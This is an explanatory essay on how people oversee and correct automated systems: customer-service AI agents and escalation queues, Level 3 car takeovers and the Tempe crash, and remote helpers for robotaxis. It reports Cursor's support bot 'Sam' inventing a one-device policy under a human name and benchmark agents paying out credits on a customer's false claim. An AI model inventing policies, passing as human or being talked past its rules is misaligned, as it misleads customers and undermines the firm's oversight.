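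Later, someone reviews a sample of finished calls. If the reviewer finds a mistake the firm can still reverse, someone has to ring the customer back.

### Errors that nobody can take back

Disclosed data is the clearest example. If an agent reads out a customer's new address to a violent former partner, no later call can undo it. *VAmoS Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents on banking calls, points out that an unauthorised disclosure leaves the database unchanged, so a check of the final records doesn't find it. A firm that audits only refunds and account changes will also miss such disclosures.

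A missed emergency can do harm within minutes. Someone who rings an energy supplier about a bill may mention in passing that the kitchen smells of gas. The AI agent should tell the caller to leave the building and ring the emergency line before it hands the call to a person, because the caller may wait in a queue while the gas builds up. Similarly, if a caller reports a stolen bank card, the agent should block the card before handing over the call, since unblocking a card is far easier than recovering the money.

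Advice is harder to classify because a wrong answer is harmless until the customer acts on it, and the firm usually can't see when that happens. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) mentions a wire transfer that the recipient refuses to return and a misunderstanding that affects a patient's health. Two well-known failures of customer-service software involved more ordinary advice.

### Two answers that nobody checked

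*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, describes the first case. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot said that the airline had reduced bereavement fares and that customers who had "already travelled" could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the airline did not accept applications after the trip. Moffatt bought the outbound ticket that day and the return ticket five days later.

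Moffatt phoned the airline on the day of the first booking, and a human representative estimated the bereavement fare at about $380 each way. There is no evidence that they discussed when to apply. The representative could have corrected the chatbot's answer, but the call made no difference because neither of them had a reason to bring that answer up.

Moffatt applied for the reduced fare on 17 November and sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's answer the following February. A representative then admitted to "misleading words" but pointed out that the answer had linked to the correct policy. The airline could still have undone the harm by paying the difference. Instead it argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers found that the chatbot was "just a part of Air Canada's website" and awarded Moffatt C$812.02,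 including C$650.88 in damages.

Rivers also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. The link was the only safeguard in the conversation, so the customer had to supervise the chatbot without being told to. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have used a language model.

The second case certainly involved AI. In April 2025, users of Cursor, a coding assistant made by Anysphere, found that it logged them out when they switched devices. One wrote to customer support and, as eWeek reported, got an email from "Sam" that described the logouts as a security measure, because each subscription supposedly covered only one device. Sam was a bot, and Cursor had no such policy. The story spread among developers, some of whom reported cancelling their subscriptions. Co-founder Michael Truell then apologised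 on Reddit and said customers could use as many machines as they liked. The logouts apparently came from a fault that created unwanted sessions on slow connections, according to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*.

The user had reported a real fault, and the bot explained it away. A support worker who had never heard of the policy might have asked an engineer. The bot's human name made matters worse, because customers who think they are already writing to a person have no reason to ask for one. Anysphere has since started labelling the AI's replies.

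In both cases the software only produced words, so a limit on refunds or a ban on account changes would not have stopped either answer. The harm also had little to do with how long the error lasted. Air Canada's dispute with one customer took 15 months and ended in a small bill, while Anysphere corrected its error within days and still lost customers.

### What AI agents can do on test calls

The main family of customer-service tests began with *τ-bench* ("tau-bench", 2024). A language model plays a customer with a goal, such as exchanging an item or changing a flight. The AI agent being tested talks to this customer, follows the firm's written policy and uses tools to look up or change records. A program then compares the final database with the correct one.

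A firm that gets the same request from thousands of customers needs an agent that handles it correctly every time. τ-bench therefore introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that all of k separate attempts at a task succeed. If an agent tries a task n times and succeeds s times, the estimate for that task is:

pass^k = (ways to choose k of the s successes) / (ways to choose k of the n attempts)

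The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks. If an agent succeeds in six of eight attempts at one task, its pass^1 for that task is 75%. Its pass^4 is only 21%, because just 15 of the 70 possible sets of four attempts contain no failures. Programmers often use a similar-looking measure, pass@k, which requires only one success in k attempts. The same agent's pass@4 would be 100%. That measure suits code, where a test can pick out the version that works, but an agent has only one attempt at each caller's request.

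Pass^k also distinguishes between agents with the same average success rate. Suppose one agent always solves half of the tasks and always fails the other half, while another has a 50% chance of solving each task. Both have a pass^1 of 50%, but the first has a pass^4 of 50% and the second about 6%. The first is much easier to supervise because the firm can find out which requests it fails and send those straight to staff, whereas the second could fail on any call.

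*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) is a harder version set in a fictional bank. The agent has to find the rules, and some of its own tools, in 698 documents. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the bank's policy and the recent transactions require it to cancel the card instead. The best pass^1 in March 2026 was 25.5%, from OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The best pass^4 was 13.4%, from the same model with a different search tool. With that tool its pass^1 was 24.7%, and if it had had a 24.7% chance of success on every task, its pass^4 would have been only 0.4%. So it did some tasks quite reliably and nearly always failed others, which is better than being equally unreliable on all of them.

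Scores have since doubled. On Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, which ranks models on the same banking tasks, Qwen3.8 Max has the highest score, 51.3%, and two other models score above 50%. Agents were already scoring much higher on the easier, original retail, airline and telecom tasks. Ray and colleagues report 85% for GPT-5 on text versions of these.

The types of failure will probably remain relevant after the scores are out of date. Finding the right document was only part of the difficulty, because the best pass^1 rose only to 39.7% when Shi and colleagues gave the agents the exact documents they needed. About 23% of the failures came from inefficient searching and unfounded assumptions. For instance, a customer asks which account has the best referral bonus, and the agent assumes that the customer means credit cards. In about 4% of the failures, the agent trusted the customer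 too much. One simulated customer claimed that the bank had approved all their disputed charges, and many agents paid out the credits although the system showed a dispute still under review. The agent doesn't notice a problem in either example, so a low-confidence trigger would be unlikely to help.

AI agents find the same work harder by voice than by text. Ray and colleagues tested voice agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI on the same 278 tasks as the text models. The voice agents completed 31% to 51% of the tasks with clear audio and 26% to 38% with noise, interruptions and varied accents. Accents reduced the xAI agent's performance by 38% from its clear-audio level but had almost no effect on Google's. The agents date from late 2025 and early 2026, so newer ones may well do better. Consistency was still a problem in July 2026, when VAmoS Bench tested eleven voice agents on the same 100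 banking scenarios. One agent's completion rate varied by 17 percentage points between runs.

Agents also do worse when the customer has to carry out some of the steps, such as changing a setting on a phone. *DuplexWorld* (2026) cites a drop of 18 to 25 points on an earlier telecom test when agents had to guide a user instead of acting alone. Guiding users is a large part of real technical support.

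None of these scores translates directly into a share of real calls. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of τ-bench, reports that the original still contains tasks that are impossible to solve or have no single right answer, and that its way of combining scores overstates some models' performance. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) replaced the simulated customers with real people and found that they behaved differently. In Shi and colleagues' test, the simulated customers rarely made an error that spoiled a task (4 of 194 conversations), but they didn't ramble or use slang as real callers do.

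### What firms report

Firms usually publish the share of requests their AI "handles", which can mean that it solved the problem or merely that no employee took part. Klarna, a Swedish payments company and the most discussed example, announced in February 2024 that its assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time staff. According to Klarna's own figures, reported by Fortune (2024), the assistant handled two-thirds of customer service chats, cut the average conversation from 11 minutes to two, and reduced repeat inquiries by 25%. The drop in repeat inquiries is the best evidence of quality, because customers with unsolved problems tend to come back.

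In May 2025 chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski announced that Klarna was recruiting people so that customers could always reach a human. The AI assistant still handled two-thirds of inquiries, CX Dive reported, and Siemiatkowski insisted that AI was getting more of the work, according to an interview summarised in OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO*. Finextra and others took the recruitment as a retreat from AI, which therefore seems half right at most. By early 2026 Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 full-time staff, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*.

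Klarna had never stopped using people. The assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, and if that was two-thirds of the total, staff handled more than a million others. Siemiatkowski hoped the new recruits would eventually replace the few thousand people Klarna employed through outside contractors. The recruits would log in from home in "an Uber-type of setup" (quoted in PYMNTS, *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*), which makes it easier to add people when the queue gets long.

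In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia declared 45 customer service jobs redundant after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had cut calls by 2,000 a week, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*. Staff said that calls were rising, that the bank was offering overtime, and that team leaders had to answer phones, according to *WIN*, a Finance Sector Union notice to its members. The union took the bank to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank withdrew the cuts and told Information Age that it "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations".

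Even if the bank's figure of 2,000 calls a week was correct, it looks too low to justify 45 jobs. If each call takes six minutes, that is 200 hours of conversation a week, or the work of five or six full-time employees. The calls would have to last most of an hour each to occupy 45 people, and a bot presumably takes the short ones first.

Other evidence also suggests that AI has replaced fewer call-centre workers than the headlines imply. Gibson (2026), in *AI’s effect on customer service headcount*, reports that only 21% of the 275 customer service leaders surveyed by the research firm Gartner had cut staff because of AI, by an average of 16.7%. That is an average cut of about 3.5% across all the firms, ignoring differences in their size. *Customer Service Operations* (2026), a mathematical model of chatbots as a first point of contact, suggests one explanation. A firm that adds a chatbot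 may do best to keep its staff and have them give better service on the remaining calls.

Figures for escalation itself are scarcer. Klarna's two-thirds figure implies that about a third of chats went to people. Eight months after the Sam affair, AI handled 80% of employees' requests to Anysphere's internal help desk, according to Truell in *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk* (Nolan, 2025). Employees are easier to serve than the public, and they can always ask a colleague in person.

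*AI Customer Service Shift* (2026) describes how Upfirst, which sells AI receptionists, analysed 450,000 calls. Most hang-ups came in the first few seconds, before the caller had said anything to the AI. Fewer callers hung up on receptionists that disclosed they were AI or could transfer calls, although the settings explained only about 13% of the variation between receptionists. If a firm counts every call without a transfer as handled by AI, these hang-ups make its figures look better.

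### How long a caller waits for a person

When an AI agent escalates a call, the caller's wait depends on how many other callers need a person. Call centres estimate this wait with the Erlang C formula, which assumes that calls arrive at random at a steady average rate, that their lengths follow an exponential distribution, and that nobody hangs up while waiting.

The first step is to work out the load, a, which is the average number of staff the calls would keep busy. Suppose that a centre gets 1,000 calls an hour, its AI agent escalates 10% of them, and each escalated call takes a person six minutes. That makes 100 calls an hour at a tenth of an hour each, so a = 10. With N staff, the chance that a caller has to wait is:

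P(wait) = X / (X + 1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(N−1)/(N−1)!), where X = (a^N / N!) · N / (N − a)

The mean wait over all callers, including those who get through at once, is:

mean wait = P(wait) × average call length / (N − a)

With 12 staff and a load of 10, 45% of callers have to wait. The mean wait is 0.45 × 6 minutes / 2, or about 81 seconds. The table shows what happens if the AI agent escalates slightly more calls:

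| Share escalated | Load (a) | Callers who wait | Mean wait | Callers who wait over five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 45% | 81 seconds | 8% |
| 11% | 11 | 69% | 4.2 minutes | 30% |
| 12% | 12 | all, eventually | grows without limit | all, eventually |

One extra percentage point triples the wait, because the denominator N − a falls from 2 to 1 and more callers have to queue. At 12%, calls arrive on average exactly as fast as 12 people can finish them, but they arrive unevenly. When too few callers come for a few minutes, some staff sit idle, and they have no spare capacity later to make up the lost time, so the queue tends to keep growing.

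In this example, a manager who looks only at the share of calls the AI agent handles by itself would see a drop of two points, from 90% to 88%. The centre still has 12 trained people on duty, but they are all talking to customers, and a caller who needs one of them within five minutes may have no realistic chance of getting through in time.

Longer calls have the same effect as more calls. If the average escalated call takes seven minutes and 12 seconds instead of six minutes, the load reaches 12 even with 10% of calls escalated. A bad handover that makes callers explain everything again could easily add that much time. A better AI agent could too, because it would solve the easy cases and leave the staff with the long ones.

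In practice the queue does stop growing, because people hang up. Some ring again and add to the load, and some give up on a problem that needed a person. Two more staff would bring the mean wait at 12% down to about 87 seconds. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) cites a classic result that the number of spare staff a centre needs grows only with the square root of its load, so large centres have an advantage. With ten times as many calls and 120 staff, the mean wait would be under a second at 10% and under ten seconds at 11%. At 12% the wait would still grow without limit. The formula also assumes a steady flow of calls, so it doesn't cover sudden surges, which matter more for robotaxis.

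*SARC* (2026), a framework for controlling AI agents, applies Erlang C to escalation in general. It counts escalation as too slow if the expected wait is longer than the time in which someone can still undo the action, and calls human involvement "a measurable property of the queueing system". The test is useful, but averages can mislead here too. If the limit is five minutes, the centre that escalates 10% of its calls passes easily, yet one caller in 12 waits more than five minutes.

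If nobody can answer in time, SARC requires the system to treat the action as denied. This is sensible for a refund, because the customer only has to wait for the money. But denying a request to block a stolen card is more dangerous than approving it, so a firm needs to choose the fallback separately for each kind of request.

### Caps, restricted actions and samples

Since a person may come too late or not at all, firms also limit what an AI agent can do in the meantime. A cap on refunds is the simplest limit. The payment software should enforce it, because a customer may be able to persuade the agent to ignore a rule that exists only in its instructions. A cap of $50 per refund does little if a customer can ask ten times, or if a trick that works spreads online, so the firm also needs caps per customer and per day.

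Call centres can also restrict which actions the agent can take. For example, it may be able to change a delivery date but have no tool for closing an account. Limits on what the agent can read matter as much as limits on what it can change, because a refund can't make up for a disclosed address. The safest arrangement is to give the agent no account access until the caller has passed the identity check, and then access only to that caller's account. A stranger then can't persuade the agent to disclose account details, because it can't see any.

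Wrong advice needs a different remedy, since all the agent does is talk to customers. A firm can restrict answers about policy to approved text, although Air Canada's correct web page did not help Moffatt. It can also commit in advance to honouring what its agent tells customers, up to a certain sum. That makes many wrong answers reversible at a known price, and it would have cost Air Canada less than losing the case. When the firm cannot keep a promise, or the agent has invented a restriction, as Cursor's did, the firm has to search its records for everyone who got the same answer and write to them.

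Sampling finds errors that neither the agent nor the caller noticed. If staff review a random 2% of calls, a given error will have occurred in an average of 50 calls by the time one is sampled, whatever the error rate. With a refund cap of $50, the average loss by then is at most $2,500, assuming the reviewer recognises the error. Christiano's low-stakes condition uses the same calculation, damage per decision times the number of decisions. Fifty disclosed addresses would be far too many. Firms can do better by selecting some calls for review, such as those where the agent opened an account after a failed identity check or the customer rang again within a day.

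Stricter limits also send more calls to staff. If halving the refund cap raises the share of calls escalated from 10% to 12%, the centre with 12 staff prevents some bad refunds but can no longer answer urgent calls in time. It would have to hire two more people before lowering the cap.

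## Cars with a driver who must take back control

In a partly automated car, the person who can correct the system is already in the driver's seat, so there is no queue for human help. But the driver still has to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act, and traffic may allow only a second or two for all of this. A driver looking at a phone can use up all of that time before touching the brake.

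On the SAE scale, the driver of a Level 2 car must watch the road continuously, while the driver of a Level 3 car may look away until the car requests a takeover. A Level 2 system can make a mistake without warning because it cannot alert the driver to something it has not detected. If its camera misses a stationary lorry, the driver has to spot it.

Level 2 and Level 3 cars differ in who has to deal with sudden danger. If a deer runs in front of a Level 2 car and the system doesn't react, the driver has to brake. A Level 3 car has to brake by itself, because a driver who is reading the news can't respond in a second.

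### A Level 3 handover, step by step

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the conditions for approving cars that keep to their lane for long periods without driver input. The original version limited them to 60 km/h, and the version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h. The lane-keeping system may run only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic.

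Suppose that such a car is travelling at 100 km/h when it detects that roadworks have removed the lane markings ahead. The handover then goes as follows:

1. The car immediately issues a takeover request, which the regulation calls a "transition demand". It switches off any film or game on its own screens and keeps driving. It may slow down, but it should not stop unless something is in the way.
2. If the driver doesn't respond, the car makes the warning stronger within four seconds.
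3. The driver can take over by steering, by braking or accelerating with a hand on the wheel, or by switching the system off.
4. If the driver still hasn't responded, the car starts a stopping manoeuvre, no earlier than ten seconds after the request began. It turns on its hazard lights and brakes at no more than about 4 m/s². It stops on the hard shoulder if it is able to change lanes safely, and otherwise in its own lane.

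After such a stop, the driver can't use the system again until the next time they start the engine.

The car must wait at least the ten seconds before it begins to stop, and it may give the driver longer. After a severe failure, it can begin stopping at once. When the car knows about an event in advance, such as its motorway exit, it must make the request early enough to wait, brake and stop before reaching it.

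If a load falls off a lorry, the driver may have no time to take back control. When avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 5 m/s², the car must make an emergency manoeuvre itself, with full braking if necessary. The ten-second wait for the driver is safe only because the car is supposed to keep driving competently throughout.

The car must also check that somebody is available to take over. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt, the car issues a takeover request. It must also have detected at least two signs of an available driver, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, within the last 30 seconds. If it hasn't, it gives a warning for up to 15 seconds and then issues a takeover request. A driver who falls asleep just after the last sign could therefore go undetected for 30 seconds, then sleep through 15 seconds of warnings and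 ten seconds of the takeover request. The car could still be moving at full speed after those 55 seconds, and at 130 km/h it would have travelled almost two kilometres. A good camera would detect closed eyes much sooner, but the regulation doesn't require one.

### How long drivers take to respond

The best-known figure for takeover time comes from *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. In a typical experiment, a person sits in a driving simulator that steers itself, and often reads or uses a phone, until a warning sounds or a hazard appears. The researchers then measure how long the person takes to brake, steer or press a button.

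The average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for particular experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had no reason to hurry. Comparisons within the same experiment show what lengthens the time:

| Difference between conditions | Added to the mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Warning that is only visual, instead of a sound or vibration | 1.4 s |
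| More time available before the hazard or system limit | 1.4 s |
| Holding a device such as a phone | 1.3 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of alert | 1.2 s |
| First takeover, instead of the second | 1.0 s |
| Other traffic nearby | 0.5 s |
| Looking at something hands-free | 0.3 s |

The figures for visual warnings, closed eyes and traffic each come from five or fewer studies. Age had no clear effect, perhaps because older drivers react more slowly but are also more cautious.

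Drivers who have more time to take back control take longer to do it, for instance because they check their mirrors or adjust their seat, so a slow takeover can be a good one. Some of the fastest takeovers were dangerous because drivers with little time or a heavy mental load braked or steered too hard.

These times correspond to long distances on a motorway:

| Speed | Distance in 2.7 seconds | Distance in ten seconds | Further distance to stop at 4 m/s² | Ten-second wait plus stop |
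|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 45 m | 167 m | 35 m | about 200 m |
| 100 km/h | 75 m | 278 m | 96 m | about 370 m |
| 130 km/h | 98 m | 361 m | 163 m | about 520 m |

A safety margin has to be longer than the 2.7-second average, because crashes depend on the slowest responses. Zhang and colleagues found that response times varied most in the conditions with the longest averages. The averages also leave out participants who never responded. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and people in a simulator know they can't get hurt. Many participants faced several takeovers in one experiment, which made them faster than a driver who hasn't had a request for months.

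Takeover time also does not measure when the driver understands the situation. In many of the studies, timing ended when the driver had turned the wheel by two degrees or pressed the brake pedal a tenth of the way. A startled driver can do either without knowing whether there is a car in the next lane.

### The hardest moments and the least practice

Industrial psychologists knew about this problem decades before cars could steer themselves. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how operators of manually controlled plants came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system has had no such preparation and must act on very little information.

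Bainbridge's main argument is that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, including dealing with abnormal conditions. The operator then gets little practice at anything, and timing, fine control and the ability to recall how the system behaves all deteriorate without use. But a takeover usually means that something has gone wrong, so it calls for more skill than ordinary operation.

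Watching for rare faults is also hard. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't maintain visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can detect faults instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve this either, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

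Bainbridge was writing mainly about process plants, where a shutdown is sometimes simple and an operator may have minutes to think. Drivers have less time, so her conclusion about fast failures is more relevant to cars. If a failure develops within seconds, the response has to be automatic, and if engineers can't build a reliable one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they shouldn't build the system. For slower failures, she recommends regular hands-on control or practice in a simulator. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, since they get the least experience of intervening.

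She also worried that automated plants were relying on skills their operators had learned by running them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. The same could happen with cars. Most people who supervise a car today spent years driving one themselves, and people who learn in cars that do most of the steering may be worse at taking over.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that engineers treat the variability of human performance as a liability, even though procedures, training and automation would not work without people who adapt to circumstances. This is a fair objection to removing the driver from every decision, but it does not make a distracted driver a better safeguard, because drivers can adapt only to what they have noticed.

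### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its experimental driving system struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber intended the system to drive without supervision eventually, but during tests the operator had the duties of a Level 2 driver and was supposed to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake.

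The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last few seconds from the car's data and a camera that faced the operator. This timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph (71 km/h) | Looks down towards the centre console |
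| 5.6 | Detects the woman by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Changes the classification repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other"; predicts no collision | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
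| 1.2 | Predicts a collision; begins a one-second delay before any emergency braking | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |
| 0 | Impact at about 39 mph (63 km/h) | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

The sensors detected the woman in good time, but the software failed to predict her path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions and treated her as a new object. It also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to watch for them.

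Uber's design prevented the system from braking hard as soon as it predicted a collision. Engineers were concerned about false alarms, so they had added a one-second delay during which the system could check the hazard or the operator could take over. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, it would brake hard only if it could avoid the collision entirely without exceeding its braking limit of 7 m/s². By then it couldn't, and the design did not allow full braking just to make an impact less severe.

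Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes might receive conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its standard system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but in a track test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, the standard car also avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it.

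The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, according to the provider's records. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no interaction. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the console, once for 26.5 seconds.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. There was little time to spare, however. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, and the driver would have had to brake fully within 1.9 seconds of that point to stop before reaching the woman. In the experiments that Zhang and colleagues collected, takeovers in urgent situations took 2.25 seconds on average. A driver who saw her earlier could have stopped, and one who braked slightly too late could still have slowed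 the car a lot before hitting her.

The NTSB attributed the operator's distraction to automation complacency, in which people monitor an automated system less carefully than they should, typically because it rarely fails. Researchers have found it in air traffic control, aviation and industrial monitoring. Complacency seems to be only part of the explanation in Tempe, because the operator started streaming about three minutes before the car reached a public road. She had therefore decided to break a rule before the system had done any driving that evening. But she had also completed the route 73 times in automated mode, and a person is more likely to risk watching television at the wheel if the car has nearly always driven without problems.

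A more reliable system can be more dangerous under supervision if its driver pays less attention. Suppose that a Level 2 system makes two serious errors per 1,000 hours and its driver catches 90% of them, so that 0.2 errors get through. If an update halves the errors but the driver relaxes and catches only 50%, 0.5 get through. How far attention actually falls would have to be measured, but a lower error rate alone doesn't show that the car and driver together have become safer.

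Uber could have discovered the problem, because its cars had cameras facing the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. When they looked, usually after someone had reported a colleague, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy in less than a year. About five months before the crash, Uber had also reduced the crew of each car from two people to one.

### Monitoring drivers and warning them earlier

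After the crash, Uber installed cameras that alert an operator who looks away from the road for several seconds and send a report to a supervisor. It put a second person back in each car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, and kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on. The NTSB concluded that the cameras and the second person began to address the lack of oversight. This conclusion is a judgement about the design and doesn't measure how many late responses it prevents.

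Gaze alerts would very likely have gone off many times in Tempe, where the operator looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. They are less useful when a driver faces the road but is thinking about something else. The driver checks in Regulation 157 have a similar limitation, because blinking and head movements show that someone is awake but not that they know what is in the next lane. Bainbridge's operators who copied down numbers without noticing them would have passed such a check.

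The evidence for longer warnings is somewhat better. According to one earlier review that Zhang and colleagues summarise, a fully distracted driver needs at least seven seconds, and another review considered ten seconds adequate. With longer warnings, drivers took over later but usually did it better. The regulation's ten-second warning is therefore reasonable for an average driver, although Zhang and colleagues warn that their own data can't establish a safe limit.

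A long warning is possible only if the car recognises the problem early. At 130 km/h, it must do so about 520 metres ahead to give the driver ten seconds and still have room to stop. Zhang and colleagues recommend longer-range sensors or radio links for sharing hazard warnings between cars. Neither would help when the system misinterprets what it detects. Uber's system had tracked the woman for more than four seconds before it predicted a collision, so a rule requiring it to warn the operator ten seconds in advance would have made no difference.

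Simpler measures, such as giving drivers practice and keeping devices out of their hands, could each save about a second. Drivers took back control about a second sooner the second time than the first, and holding a device delayed them by 1.3 seconds. Regulation 157 requires the car to switch off films on its own screens when it issues a takeover request, but a film on the driver's phone keeps playing.

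### Level 3 cars on sale in late 2026

Mercedes-Benz and BMW sold Level 3 systems for a few years. Mercedes introduced Drive Pilot in 2022, and it was the only system in the United States that let the driver of a private car look away, according to Dnistran in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*. BMW added Personal Pilot L3 to its 7 Series in March 2024. heise online's *Autonomous Driving* reported that it cost €6,000 and worked on motorways at up to 60 km/h.

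Both companies dropped their systems from the revised versions of these cars in 2026, which appears to leave no new Level 3 car on sale in Germany or the United States. S&P Global (2026) reports that Stellantis, which owns Peugeot and Jeep, had already shelved its system in 2025. BMW's head of development, Joachim Post, said in March that demand was too low to make Level 3 profitable. Drive Pilot had reached 95 km/h in Germany, but it worked only in limited conditions and places. According to TechInsights' *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026), BMW had managed the handover problem without solving it.

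Both carmakers have turned to more capable Level 2 systems instead, although WardsAuto reports that Mercedes is also developing a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h). Mercedes plans to launch its new Level 2 system, which allows hands-free motorway driving at that speed, in Germany at the end of 2026 and across the US during 2027 (Ashby, 2026, *Mercedes-Benz announces hands-free driving for Germany and the US*). The system can also change lanes to overtake without the driver's command. But the driver must always be ready to take over and has to notice the system's mistakes without waiting for a request. Drivers could legally watch a film at 95 km/h in the old car, but the new one requires them to monitor the road at 130 km/h while having nothing to do for most of the journey.

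## Robotaxis: distant staff who answer questions

A robotaxi has an empty driver's seat, so nobody has to watch the road for hours with nothing to do. A helper in an office, possibly in another state or on another continent, usually looks at the car only when it sends a question. The helper therefore starts every case without knowing what has just happened, and the car must handle the situation without help until an answer arrives.

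In what companies call remote assistance, a distant person gives advice or answers to a vehicle that keeps driving itself. In remote driving, a distant person controls the steering, braking or speed. Most public detail about how companies use the two comes from letters that seven of them wrote to US Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. One of these is *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), from a developer of driverless lorries.

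### One request, step by step

Suppose a parked van and a row of cones block a robotaxi's lane as it approaches a hotel entrance to pick up a passenger. A car run by Motional, one of the seven companies, would stop and send its remote staff a request with information about the scene and a proposed plan. Software then assigns the request to an available agent. At Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, agents need separate certification for each type of request, because the questions range from whether a passenger left the car dirty to how to get round an obstacle.

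The agent looks at images from the car's cameras. Zoox also lets its staff hear audio from the car's microphones and see the car's planned moves. The agent then approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row to get past the blockage. When the answer arrives, the car checks it against what its sensors detect at that moment, and it should not move if something is in the way. In a video Waymo published, a car delays taking a suggested path because a cyclist is about to cross it.

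Waymo says in its letter that its cars resolve the "vast majority" of their requests themselves before an agent replies. A car that can withdraw a question loses little by asking early, like the software agents in Wang and colleagues' model, so a large number of requests wouldn't prove that the car often needs help.

If nobody answers, the vehicle needs a fallback. Aurora requires its lorries to stay safe without a response, for instance by pulling off the freeway, and Waymo's cars look for a place to pull over if they lose the connection.

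### Moving a car from a distance

Of the seven companies, only Tesla describes letting its staff drive the cars remotely. They may take control only as a last resort, when the car is moving at no more than 2 mph (3 km/h), and they can't exceed 10 mph (16 km/h). Tesla wants to be able to move a car out of an awkward position without waiting for someone to reach it.

Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has a tool for moving a car that has stopped in a lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent in the United States can make the car creep forward at 2 mph for a short distance, with the steering at a fixed angle, until it is out of the lane. In February 2026 Waymo said nobody had ever used the tool outside training. Using it would come close to driving the car, if only for a few metres, so the boundary between advice and control is less clear than Waymo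 suggests.

The speed limits make sense because a remote driver controls the car continuously, making several corrections a second. With a one-way latency of 300 milliseconds, the driver sees where the car was 0.3 seconds ago, and any correction takes another 0.3 seconds to arrive. In those 0.6 seconds, a car at 2 mph moves about half a metre and a car at 65 mph moves 17 metres.

### The Senate inquiry

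Senator Edward J. Markey sent the seven companies 14 questions each on 3 February 2026. His office published the results as *Remote Back Seat Operators*. None of the companies disclosed how often its staff intervene.

Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that the number of requests is not material because so many resolve themselves. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, said that companies have no standard way of counting and that the numbers could mislead. These points are reasonable, but they are better reasons to agree on a definition than to publish nothing. Motional did say that help with unusual stationary obstacles had fallen from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%. The drop shows which problem its engineers have worked on, but because these figures are shares, they don't show whether the total number of interactions has fallen.

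The companies were more open about where their staff work and how long signals take to reach them. A dash means Markey's office published no figure.

| Company | Location of remote staff | Typical one-way latency | Worst case | Direct control of the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | – | – | None |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms | 500 ms | None |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms to staff, 80 ms back | – | None |
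| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | – | None |
| Tesla | Texas, California | – | – | Up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 ms (US), 250 ms (Philippines) | – | 2 mph nudge |
| Zoox | United States | – | 333 ms | None |

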